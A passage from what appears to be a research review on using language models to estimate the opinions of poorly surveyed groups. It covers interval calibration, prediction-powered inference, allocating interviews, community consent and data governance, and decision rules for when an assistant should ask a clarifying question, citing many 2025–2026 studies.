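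$$\hat k = \max\{k : G(i) \le \alpha/2 \ \text{ for all } i \le k\}$$

For a 95% interval, α is 5%, so the observed misses may not exceed 2.5%. The limit is half of α because the survey average is itself uncertain. When an interval lies entirely above the true value, the survey average falls below the true value only about half the time. The other half of the time, it may land inside the interval, and the miss then goes uncounted.

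The researchers also widen all the intervals by a factor of √C, because a biased model may otherwise never reach the target coverage, even with very few answers. Dividing the chosen number of answers by C gives the model's effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. On 385 questions about American public opinion, GPT-4o had an effective sample size of about 58, the largest of the eight models tested. On questions about how students would do in mathematics tests, all the models had effective sample sizes of about 20 or less. These models are old, and a current one may do better.

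On an evenly divided yes/no question, 58 random respondents would give a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. An estimate that precise would be valuable for a low-data group, but the figure of 58 is for Americans. The coverage guarantee is also an average over questions drawn at random from the same pool as those used to choose the number, so a model could do badly on religion and still keep its overall coverage by doing well on most other topics. With the 231 questions that Huang and colleagues used to choose the number, the proof guarantees only about 86% coverage for a nominal 95% interval, although measured coverage was close to the target or better.

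None of this guarantees correct confidence for a new group. Suppose a researcher uses the American figure for a group about which the model has no information beyond the average of all groups. If groups vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, an interval of 13 points either way contains the true share only about 61% of the time. The researcher could use data on many groups, instead of many questions, to choose the number of simulated answers, but would then have to assume the new group resembles those groups. If members of the new group can answer even a few questions, prediction-powered inference can use their answers to correct the simulated ones directly.

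### Correcting the distribution of answers

The methods so far widen the interval around the model's estimate. Another approach is to correct the estimate itself. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted regressions that predict the share of people who choose an answer option from the share the model estimates. If a model's estimate is 60% where the real share tends to be about 30%, the regression lowers such estimates. The corrected shares must then be rescaled to add up to 100%.

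The researchers tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, including the World Values Survey, and kept some questions out of the fitting. They scored similarity to the human answers on a 100-point scale based on the Wasserstein distance. The correction raised the score in about 95% of the combinations of data set, model and prompting method, by 16.3 points on average. Most of the gain came from correcting for a poor prompting method, which built each distribution from five separate answers. Among the five main models, scores for this method typically rose from about 64 to 85, while scores for percentages that the models wrote out rose only from about 80 to 85. One to ten example distributions of human answers were often enough to fit the correction.

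The correction probably needs so little data because it learns something very simple. On the World Values Survey, Claude, Llama and Mistral had the same corrected score as one another within each income group (82.2 for high, 80.2 for middle and 82.4 for low), although their original scores differed by up to 11 points. The scores would match like this if the correction ignored the models' output and gave each option about the same share. Such an answer may well be better than a badly overconfident one, but it contains no information about any group.

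The prompts in the comparison by world region named no group, so the model's answers were the same for every region.

| Region | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| Western Europe | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

The correction moved the models' default answers away from the regions they had matched best and towards the others. These results are averages over five models, and much of the improvement comes from OLMo, a small model. Claude's overall score on the same survey fell from 89.3 to 87.7. The test had only four to six examples per region, so few of the individual changes are statistically reliable.

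Kambhatla and colleagues expect that a separate correction for each group would work better. But for small groups, each correction would depend on very few answers, which was also the problem with the separate thresholds. The corrected distribution also has no interval, so the clinic would still not know how far to trust it.

### Personas built from measured values

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, give the model better information before it answers. Prompts usually describe a simulated person by age, education and country, so the model has to infer that person's values. They instead took real respondents' answers to ten World Values Survey items on topics such as religion, authority and tolerance. They turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You" and had the model respond to other questions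 as that person. They then averaged the responses of many such personas to get the estimate for the country.

The tests covered 12 models and ten countries, nine of them chosen because their values are far from the world average in different directions. In most cases, the value personas were more accurate than prompts that gave only a country or demographic traits. The largest gains were in countries that training data probably represents poorly, such as Ghana. Prompts without values did fairly well for the United Kingdom and much worse for these countries, so the personas narrowed the gap. Accuracy levelled off after relatively few personas.

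The simulated answers still varied too little. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the distribution, but this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore add a second term that restores the average. If pₖ is the model's probability for the answer with value rₖ, the corrected probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \exp(\beta r_k)$$

T controls how much the distribution spreads out, and β takes whatever value keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 75% and 5%, for an average of 3.79. Raising T to 2 lowers the probability of answer 4 to 49%, but also lowers the average to 3.51. With β included, the average stays at 3.79 and answer 4 gets 54%. The researchers left out one survey question and chose T using the others. On the left-out question, the corrected spread was much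 closer to the human one.

This method suits a group that has answered a short questionnaire on general values but not the question at hand. Ten answers each from a modest number of Tamil patients might improve the clinic's estimates on many topics. The evidence for this is indirect, because some of the test questions are closely related to the items in the personas. For example, one test question is whether divorce is justifiable, and the personas include attitudes to homosexuality. Whether patients want to hear a diagnosis is less closely related to those items. Abels and colleagues also compared their personas with other prompts but not with a regression on the same ten answers, which might be as accurate. The method can't be used for a group that has answered nothing, because the personas are built from measured values.

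### What recalibration cannot add

The simplest correction is to pass a model's stated confidence through a curve fitted to its past results. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tried this on models that rated texts for qualities such as politeness and emotion. An answer counted as right if it was close enough to the human rating. Platt scaling, which uses a standard S-shaped curve, cut the calibration error of a small Qwen model's stated confidence from 0.44 to 0.03.

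After this correction, however, most answers had nearly the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy. The researchers consider such confidence right but uninformative, and prefer temperature scaling, which leaves more variation. Their results partly contradict this view. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.42 for the original confidence, 0.25 after temperature scaling and 0.22 after Platt scaling. Lower is better, so the nearly uniform confidence was the most accurate, and most of the variation it removed was probably noise.

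As the first section explained, rescaling a model's confidence cannot improve how it ranks its estimates from most to least certain. Suppose a model gives an interval of 10 points either way both for Sweden and for a region it has read almost nothing about. Recalibration could widen both intervals to 25 points either way, but it could not make one wider than the other. Doing that takes other information, such as the amount of text about each group or the disagreement between several models. Conformal prediction can use this information. It divides each past error by the error size predicted from the information, finds the threshold for these ratios, and multiplies that threshold by the predicted error size for the new group to set its interval. Groups with larger predicted errors then get wider intervals. This only helps if the information does predict errors, and checking that takes surveys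 of many groups.

When a group has no human answers, its correction has to come entirely from other groups, which assumes that the model's errors are about as large for this group as for the others. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and a 90% interval is calculated from surveyed groups. If errors are typically 1.5 times as large for unsurveyed groups, the interval will contain the true share for only 73% of them. If errors are twice as large, that falls to 59%. Nobody can check the assumption for a particular group until some of its members have answered.

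## How should a small number of human answers be collected and used?

Suppose the Sri Lankan clinic can afford to interview only 50 patients, but a language model can predict the answers of all its patients at almost no cost. The predictions are probably biased, so prediction-powered inference combines them with the trustworthy interview answers, which it uses to measure how wrong the predictions are.

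### Correcting the model with interviews

Say the clinic has records on 2,000 patients, with each one's age, sex and education. From each record, the model predicts the probability that the patient wants to hear the diagnosis first. These predictions average 40%. The clinic then interviews 50 patients chosen at random, and 33 of them (66%) want to hear it first. The model's predictions for these 50 averaged 44%, which was 22 points too low. Adding 22 points to the 40% average for all patients gives an estimate of 62%.

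In general, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar f_{all} + (\bar Y - \bar f_{interviewed})$$

f is the model's prediction for a person, Y is the person's real answer, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the average prediction for everyone in the records, and the part in brackets is the average error on the people interviewed. If the interviewees are a random sample of the people in the records, the model's bias cancels out on average, however large it is. The result differs from the plain interview figure of 66% because the 50 interviewees happened to include slightly too many patients who seemed likely to want the news.

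The interviews now only have to measure what the model fails to predict. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, express the benefit as an effective sample size:

$$n_{eff} \approx \frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

R² is the share of the variation between people's answers that the predictions explain. With an R² of 0.10, the clinic's 50 interviews are as informative as about 56 interviews without predictions. With an R² of 0.40, they are as informative as about 83.

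### When the model adds almost nothing

The method helps only if the model correctly predicts some of the differences between members of the group. If the model gives every patient the same probability, the predictions cancel out of the formula and leave the plain interview average, even if that probability is exactly right for the group as a whole.

This is a serious limitation for low-data groups, because models tend to rely on a group's name and ignore details about the person. The highest median correlation within countries in Wang's European study was 0.079, which would make 50 interviews worth 50.3 interviews. The regression in that study reached 0.210, but even that would make them worth only 52.3.

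Poor predictions can even make the estimate less precise. Statisticians therefore use a version called PPI++, which gives the model a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{all} - \bar f_{interviewed}), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{Cov(Y,f)}{Var(f)}$$

In the example, a weight of 0.5 would give 66 + 0.5 × (40 − 44) = 64%. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) calculated the best weight for questions in two American surveys. It was zero, which means ignoring the model, for 26 of 68 questions about economic behaviour with GPT-4o and for 40 of 133 mostly political questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

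Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, using census records of about three million people. Statistical models trained on earlier survey answers raised the effective sample size by 10–12% for health outcomes and by about 7% for opinions. The best language models raised it by less than 3% for both. These were small models, including GPT-5-mini, and newer ones may do better. But even the statistical models, trained on tens of thousands of answers, helped little with opinions, which suggests that opinions are hard to predict from census traits such as age, education and income.

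Language models compared better with statistical models when there were few answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with their real answers. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A language model could therefore be the better predictor for a question nobody has asked before, as long as the clinic checks the predictions against its interviews.

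### Very few answers, or very many groups

With only ten answers, partial pooling usually reduces the margin of error more than prediction-powered inference does. On an evenly divided question, ten interviews alone give a margin of about 31 points, and prediction-powered inference doesn't reduce it if the model can't distinguish between members. In the earlier example of partial pooling, ten answers left a margin of 21 points. With 100 answers, the choice hardly matters, because the margin is 10 points without pooling and 9 with it.

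Partial pooling gains precision by assuming that the new group resembles the comparison groups. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption, but its usual confidence intervals become unreliable in very small samples. A clinic with ten interviews should therefore use pooling and say which groups it pooled with. It can also pool towards the model's estimate for the group, if tests on surveyed groups have shown how large the model's errors usually are. This uses the model's information about the group as a whole, which prediction-powered inference discards.

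Researchers who study many small groups at once can also learn from the model's errors on the other groups. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) first fit a curve that predicts human answers from the model's scores, using every group except the one of interest. They then correct those predictions with that group's own answers, so the estimate doesn't depend on the groups being alike.

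They prove that the first step can improve on PPI++ only if the relationship between scores and answers is curved. Suppose the model is 20 points too low in every other group. Knowing this doesn't help, because the group's own interviews already remove a constant error, and the weight λ already corrects a constant stretching of the scores. The other groups can help if, for example, people with predictions of 10% and 40% answer alike, while those above 50% answer differently. Data from those groups can reveal this pattern, which 20 interviews in one group would be too few to show.

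Emmenegger and colleagues tried the method on 72 comparisons of chatbot answers to election questions, with 40 human-rated pairs of answers in each. The intervals were narrower than with ordinary prediction-powered inference, but nobody knows whether they contained the true values, because people rated only part of each set. In a test where one language model replaced the human raters, every method's intervals contained the true value too rarely when samples were small. Much of the problem came from estimating λ from the same few answers, and fixing λ at 1 helped. The data were ratings of text, so the method still needs to be tested on the values of small populations.

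### Dividing interviews between questions

A clinic that wants to know about several topics has to decide how many people to ask about each. Ye and Yoganarasimhan define a question's rectification difficulty, A, as the variation in people's answers that remains after the best use of the model's predictions. If w is the importance of the question and c is the cost of an answer, the number of people to ask is proportional to

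$$\sqrt{\frac{wA}{c}}$$

Suppose two questions are equally important and equally expensive, with difficulties of 0.24 and 0.06. The square roots of these difficulties have a ratio of two to one, so 67 of 100 answers should go to the harder question and 33 to the easier one. This lowers the total squared error by 10% compared with an equal split.

The difficulty of a new question is unknown before anyone answers it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict it from the question's wording, using past surveys for which they have both human and model answers. In simulations based on the two American surveys, the whole method reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with dividing interviews equally and using no model. Most of this reduction came from dividing the interviews unequally between questions. When interviews were divided equally, the model's predictions reduced the error by only 3.6%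 and 1.5%.

Since the predictions removed so little variation, a question's difficulty was usually close to the variance of people's answers. A researcher could probably get most of the benefit without a language model by asking more people about the topics that divide opinion most.

Low-data groups rarely have past surveys from which to learn how difficult each question is. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) estimates each question's difficulty during the interviews and assigns each new interview to the question where another answer should help most. On a real 68-question survey, this method matched the accuracy of dividing interviews equally among the questions, with up to 4.5% fewer human answers. In a synthetic test with larger differences between questions, it needed up to 22.7% fewer.

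The same rule can be used to divide interviews between groups. If accuracy matters equally for each group, population size doesn't appear in the formula, so a minority should get about as many interviews as the majority.

### Choosing the next question and the next person

The rule above fixes a plan for questions that the clinic already wants to ask. Adaptive group elicitation uses each round of answers to choose what to ask next and whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, start with a set of target questions that they want to predict and a set of other questions that they may ask. Each round has five steps:

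1. **Predict the answers.** A language model trained on other people's survey answers predicts how each member of the group would answer the target questions. The entropy of these predictions measures how unsure the model is about each person.
2. **Score the possible questions.** For each one, the model simulates an answer from every member and recalculates its uncertainty as if the answer were real. The expected drop in uncertainty is the question's expected information gain, and the question with the highest total is next.
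3. **Choose the respondents.** A second, smaller model, a graph neural network, places people close together if they share traits and answers. The software sorts them into clusters and picks the person nearest the centre of each.
4. **Fill in the rest.** The chosen people answer, and the network predicts the answers of everyone else.
5. **Repeat.** The real and predicted answers both go into the record for the next round.

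If H is entropy, Uᵥ stands for what is unknown about member v, and h is the record so far, the score of question x is

$$EIG(x) = \sum_v \Bigl( H(U_v \mid h) - E\bigl[H(U_v \mid h, \hat Y_{v,x})\bigr] \Bigr)$$

where Ŷ is the simulated answer.

Ding and colleagues trained the system on survey respondents from the American South and tested it on people from the West. On a national election survey, with 10% of people answering in each round, the system predicted answers to the target questions more accurately than the best alternative, with a relative gain of 17.1% after one round and 12.6% after four. For example, an increase in accuracy from 40% to 45% would be a relative gain of 12.5%. Filling in the missing answers contributed more than choosing the questions well.

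Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. In one comparison, raising the share of people asked per round from 10% to 50% increased overall accuracy only from 48.8% to 50.7%. For the tenth of respondents whose own answers improved predictions the most, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 54.5%. A small sample of a group's typical members can leave people who differ from their neighbours badly misrepresented, even when average accuracy looks good.

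### How overconfidence can steer the questions

Information gain is calculated from the model's own predictions, so it will be low for a question whose answer the model is wrongly sure of. Suppose the clinic's model gives each patient only a 2% chance of wanting to hear the diagnosis first. The entropy of that prediction is 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. This entropy limits how much the answer can be expected to reveal about any other question. The question about disclosure would therefore score at most 0.14 bits for each target question, and it would probably be among the last the system chose. But it is also the question most likely to expose the model's mistake, since nearly every patient in the Sri Lankan interviews wanted to know.

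Later steps can reinforce the error. When 10% of people answer a question, the system predicts the other 90% of the answers and treats those predictions like real answers in the next round. Ding and colleagues found that their method also improved measures of calibration, but people in the American West are not very different from those in the South. A group the model knows little about would be a harder test.

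I think the simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget for questions that the model doesn't choose. The clinic could have patients and staff pick a few questions in advance, and ask those questions regardless of their expected information gain. It should also choose some respondents at random, because the people at the centres of clusters are not a random sample and their answers can't safely supply the correction in prediction-powered inference.

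### Learning from other groups' answers

When a group has answered only a few questions, answers from other groups can show how opinions on different topics go together. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced an early method of the same name for doing this. It trained a small neural network on one group after another to predict some of a group's answers from the others. The network could then do the same for a new group without further training. On average, the method matched opinion in new American groups 7.1% better than the next-best method and opinion in new countries 8.4% better. For Nigeria, fewer than ten examples improved the match.

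However, each of these examples was the full distribution of a country's answers to a question, not one person's answer, and the surveys had about 1,000 respondents per country. With only 20 respondents, each share would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, making the examples much less reliable. The study therefore shows that a short questionnaire can be enough when many people answer it, but not that a small sample would be enough.

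Later work fine-tuned language models on survey answers from many countries and tested them on countries absent from the training data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* used World Values Survey answers from 46 countries. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct and equal 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

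| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country name | Fine-tuned, right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in training, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries not in training, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries not in training, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

New questions were much harder for the model than new countries. On new questions, it did about as well for African countries it hadn't trained on as for the countries it had. Most of the improvement had little to do with the country. With a random country name in the prompt (middle column), the model still kept about three quarters of its gain on familiar questions in new countries, and more than four fifths of its gain on new questions. It had mainly learned what distributions of survey answers usually look like. Fine-tuned models' answers also varied less between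 countries than the survey answers did.

This is a reason for the clinic to reuse the exact wording of a question that researchers have asked elsewhere. Other groups' answers to that question are probably a better guide to how a group would answer it than the group's own answers on unrelated topics.

A model can also adapt to a group from a written description. In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained a network that turns a description of a culture into small adjustments to a language model. The training data came from Reddit forums where people ask questions of groups such as Germans or Indians. On a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, the adjusted model correctly answered 70.2% of questions about countries in the training data and 67.8% of questions about other countries. On a harder true-or-false version, the scores were 40.4% and 36.3%.

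For the countries outside the training data, the unadjusted model scored 53.9% on the easier test. Telling it to play the role of someone from the country raised this to 63.9%, and the new method scored only about 4 points higher than that. For Oceania, the method did worse than a single set of adjustments trained on all regions together. The test also measures knowledge of customs, not the distribution of opinion. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users may not reflect a country's wider population, and the groups with the least data are probably also the least visible on Reddit.

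### The people who answer

Accurate estimates burden small groups more than large ones. A survey of 1,000 people in a country with 50 million adults reaches one in 50,000. In a community of 500 adults, 200 interviews would take up the time of two in five, and several research teams may want to interview the same people. Because the sample covers so much of the community, about 143 interviews there would be as precise as 200 in a large population.

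The cost c in the rule for dividing interviews can include the burden on respondents as well as the interviewer's pay. If c is four times as high for a question about dying, half as many people should have to answer it. Reusing answers from an earlier survey burdens respondents even less, if they agreed to that use.

Translation matters because prediction-powered inference treats the human answers as the truth. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that such answers are called ground truth because they define what the study measures, not because they are free of error. If a Tamil version of the question sounds more like "should doctors be blunt?" than "do you want to know?", the method will accurately estimate the answer to the wrong question, and more interviews with the same wording won't fix this. The clinic can catch some of these problems by asking a few patients to explain the question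 in their own words before the interviews begin.

The formula also can't correct for people who decline to answer. Suppose 100 randomly chosen patients are invited, 60 take part, and 42 of those 60 (70%) want to be told. If nothing is known about the other 40, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. The clinic should report how many people declined, and it shouldn't press them to answer just to get a narrower interval.

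Someone also has to decide who may speak for a community. A council or group of elders may have the authority to permit a survey, but its members' opinions can't replace everyone else's answers. Even close relatives can be poor guides to a person's views, as the Sri Lankan interviews showed. A random sample can show how opinion is divided, but it doesn't authorize anyone to decide for the group. A clinic may therefore need both permission from a community's representatives and private answers from its members.

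### Consent and the right to decline

Ordinary research ethics relies on the consent of each participant. For Indigenous peoples, the best-known additional standard is the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the older FAIR principles, which are meant to make data easier to share by making it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE addresses who benefits from the sharing and who controls it.

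*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why individual consent may not be enough. A collection of text can be completely open and still violate a community's collective authority over it. Surveys can have the same problem. If 50 members of a group each agree to an interview, the resulting estimate describes the whole group, including members who never agreed.

For a survey of values, collective benefit could mean that the clinic changes its practice in response to the results. Authority to control would give the community a say in the questions, where the answers are stored and who may use them. ELOKA, an Arctic data service, has a more detailed list of principles that also includes respect for Indigenous languages and worldviews and attention to future uses of the data. The CARE principles were written for Indigenous peoples, but the UK Data Service's *CARE data principles*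 extends them to marginalised communities, so a clinic could also follow them for other groups with little training data.

Communities also have their own rules about data. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles, which assert their control over how data about them are collected and used. The Sámi have principles on ownership and data access. In 2025, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued *CARE Directs Us Home*, which gives priority to such standards. A researcher should ask which rules a community already has before proposing general ones.

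Some communities already apply rules like these to AI. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, wrote its own licence for its language data and refused to sell its recordings to companies. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes a Hawaiian-language testing programme that set rules for AI before the work began. The programme keeps its test data under community control and bars commercial and outside research use. Neither project surveys people's values, but both show that a community can use AI without giving up control of its data.

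Many of the methods in this section improve estimates for one group by reusing another group's answers, which makes future use a particular problem. Someone who agreed to help a local clinic may not have agreed to help train a model for use in other countries. The methods also differ in how easily people can withdraw their answers. With prediction-powered inference, the clinic can delete a patient's answer and recalculate the estimate. After fine-tuning, removing the answer's influence on the model's parameters may require training the model again.

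If a group declines to be surveyed, others can still model its values from outsiders' text or from the answers of similar groups, but they won't have the evidence that could correct their guess. Simulated members cannot consent on the group's behalf. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated Canadians evaluating the country's AI strategy called for safeguards for "Indigenous data sovereignty". They may have repeated a real demand, but their answers don't count as participation by any Indigenous community.

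I think a right to decline should therefore cover modelling as well as interviews, at least for estimates that someone publishes or uses to set a default for the whole group. An assistant serving members of the group would still have to make decisions about them, but it could ask each person what they want without estimating what the group thinks.

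## When should a system ask instead of acting?

A system that never asks will sometimes act on a wrong guess, but asking about everything wastes people's time. A system can use decision theory to balance these two problems by estimating, before it asks, how much an answer would improve its decision.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants built on language models. Suppose an assistant is unsure what a person wants and gives each possibility θ a probability b(θ). If U(θ, a) measures how good action a would be, acting now is worth

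$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

An answer y to a question q changes the probabilities to b with subscript y. Averaging over the possible answers gives the value of the question:

$$VoI(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The assistant should ask a question when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. It should repeat this calculation after each answer and act once no remaining question is worth asking.

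How confident a system should be before acting without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with asking. In the clinic's choice between telling the patient first and telling the family first, suppose a wrong choice does 10 units of harm, a right one does none, and asking the patient does 1 and always settles the matter. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, acting has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − p). This is more than 1 whenever p is below 90%, so below that level it should ask. The threshold would be 99% if a mistake did 100 units of harm, and 50% if it did 2.

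Now suppose the model's stated confidence is 95%, but it is right only 60% of the time. Based on the stated confidence, the expected cost of acting is 0.5, which is less than the cost of asking, so the model acts. The real expected cost is 4, so asking would have saved the clinic 3. A gap this large between confidence and accuracy is quite possible, given how often the intervals in the study by Hobor and colleagues missed the true figure.

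Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. A model that states 60% confidence but is right 95% of the time asks a question, at a loss of 1, when acting would have had an expected loss of 0.5. In this example, an unnecessary question wastes at most 1, while failing to ask can waste up to 9. Overconfidence also does the most harm where training data is scarcest. If a model's confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy falls from 95% for a familiar group to 60% for an unfamiliar one, the expected loss that a question would prevent rises from 0.5 to 4, but the model asks about neither group.

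An overconfident model may also ignore the answers it gets. Suppose the assistant asks a relative whose report of the patient's wishes is right 80% of the time. If the assistant starts out 60% sure, the answer cuts the chance of a mistake from 40% to 20%, so asking is worth 2. If it starts out 95% sure and the relative disagrees, it will still be 83% sure of its first choice. Neither answer would change its decision, so asking is worth nothing, even if it has no downside.

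### Testing the rule

Many systems use a simpler rule, which is to ask until confidence passes a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online from a vague request. The value-of-information rule did as well as or better than the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. The results for Gemini on a mixture of animal and disease questions show how the price of a question matters:

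| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

As the penalty for each question rises, the best alternative asks fewer questions, as the theory predicts. The value-of-information rule did worse than that alternative at the two highest penalties, and at the highest it did worse than asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, the rule should not do worse than asking nothing on average, because asking nothing is one of its options. The model probably overestimated how useful the answers would be. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.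 A better decision rule therefore still depends on calibrated confidence.

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by acting, if the person can easily correct a mistake. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and then acting again after a correction. In the clinic example, suppose a correction reduces the loss from a mistake from 10 to 2. If the assistant is 60% sure, the expected loss from acting is 0.8, which is less than the loss from asking a question, so it should act. That might be right for the language of an appointment reminder, which a patient can easily change, but it would be wrong for a diagnosis, since the clinic cannot take back what it has told the family.

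Corrections also help only if people make them. If half the patients say nothing when the assistant gets it wrong, a mistake does 6 units of harm on average, and the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 83% sure. People who are ill or using their second language may be less likely to object.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions and simulated household tasks. On the household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In a test with ambiguous questions, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, but their answers did not consistently improve. Language models played all the users, and real people might answer less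 clearly or lose patience sooner.

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that models can learn to ask better questions when the task is to produce an image from an incomplete description. They trained a small model on conversations with simulated users and rewarded it for each missing detail it recovered. Training raised the share of details recovered from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. It made almost no difference when the model asked no questions, so the model had learned to ask and not just to guess. In a preregistered study, 76 people using the trained model got images closer to their targets, with fewer questions and in less time.

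Deciding when to stop asking questions was harder. When the trained models could choose, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7–13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. A clinic could avoid this problem by setting a short list of questions that the assistant must ask before any irreversible step.

### Acting, asking, confirming and hedging

An assistant has two options between acting and asking an open question. It can confirm a guess ("Shall I speak to you first?") or hedge by offering several options without committing to one. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these four responses people want. Annotators in five languages read 500 conversations and chose between possible replies. When the user's preference was clear, they chose a reply that acted on it 90% of the time. When the preference had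 become uncertain, they chose such a reply only 8.5% of the time, and chose confirming (28%), asking (27%) and hedging (27%) about equally often.

Eight models behaved differently, with 59% of their replies mainly acting on the old preference when the preference was uncertain. Given four possible replies, two of them acceptable, the models picked a suitable one 82% of the time, but they wrote a suitable reply themselves only 37% of the time. They did somewhat worse in Hindi and Indonesian than in the other three languages.

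The models mainly had trouble choosing the type of response. When the researchers specified the right type for each turn, the models produced it 95% of the time. A separate program could therefore use an estimate of uncertainty to choose the type, leaving only the wording to the model. The study is about individuals whose tastes may have changed, but an assistant that acts on a stereotype of an unfamiliar group makes a similar mistake.

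A system can also look for an existing answer before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one busy human and can search past records first. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If the chance that they do is 30% at first, and a search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 15% chance of success, the second 9% and the third 5%. For a low-data group, the chance that the records contain the answer is small from the start, so a system should ask sooner. The right time to ask depends on more than uncertainty, because an agent with other work to do while it waits can also gain from asking early.

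### Does a model's confidence control whether it answers?

The calculation so far assumes that a model acts on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this for abstention, or declining to answer. The researchers first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The model abstained on 57% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

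To show that confidence affects whether a model abstains, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it responded to new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they shifted it most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they shifted it most strongly towards high confidence. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59% to 54%. If the same mechanism operates on questions about values, any training that raises confidence without adding knowledge would also make a model less likely to abstain.

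A developer can't rely on telling a model to ask unless it is 90% sure, because the model may respond to the format of the instruction and hardly at all to the number in it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave instructions with a confidence threshold to 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at a 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

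The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues found that larger models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But Gemma barely responded to the first wording they tried, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A developer therefore has to test whether a particular model follows a particular instruction, and a high abstention rate alone does not prove that it does.

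A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's tests, this beat the instruction at a 50% threshold if the program's confidence scores had been fitted to the same kind of question. Scores fitted to one set of trivia questions and applied to another did worse than the instruction at a 75% threshold. A threshold fitted to questions about well-surveyed groups could fail in the same way for a group nobody has surveyed.

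### The off-switch game

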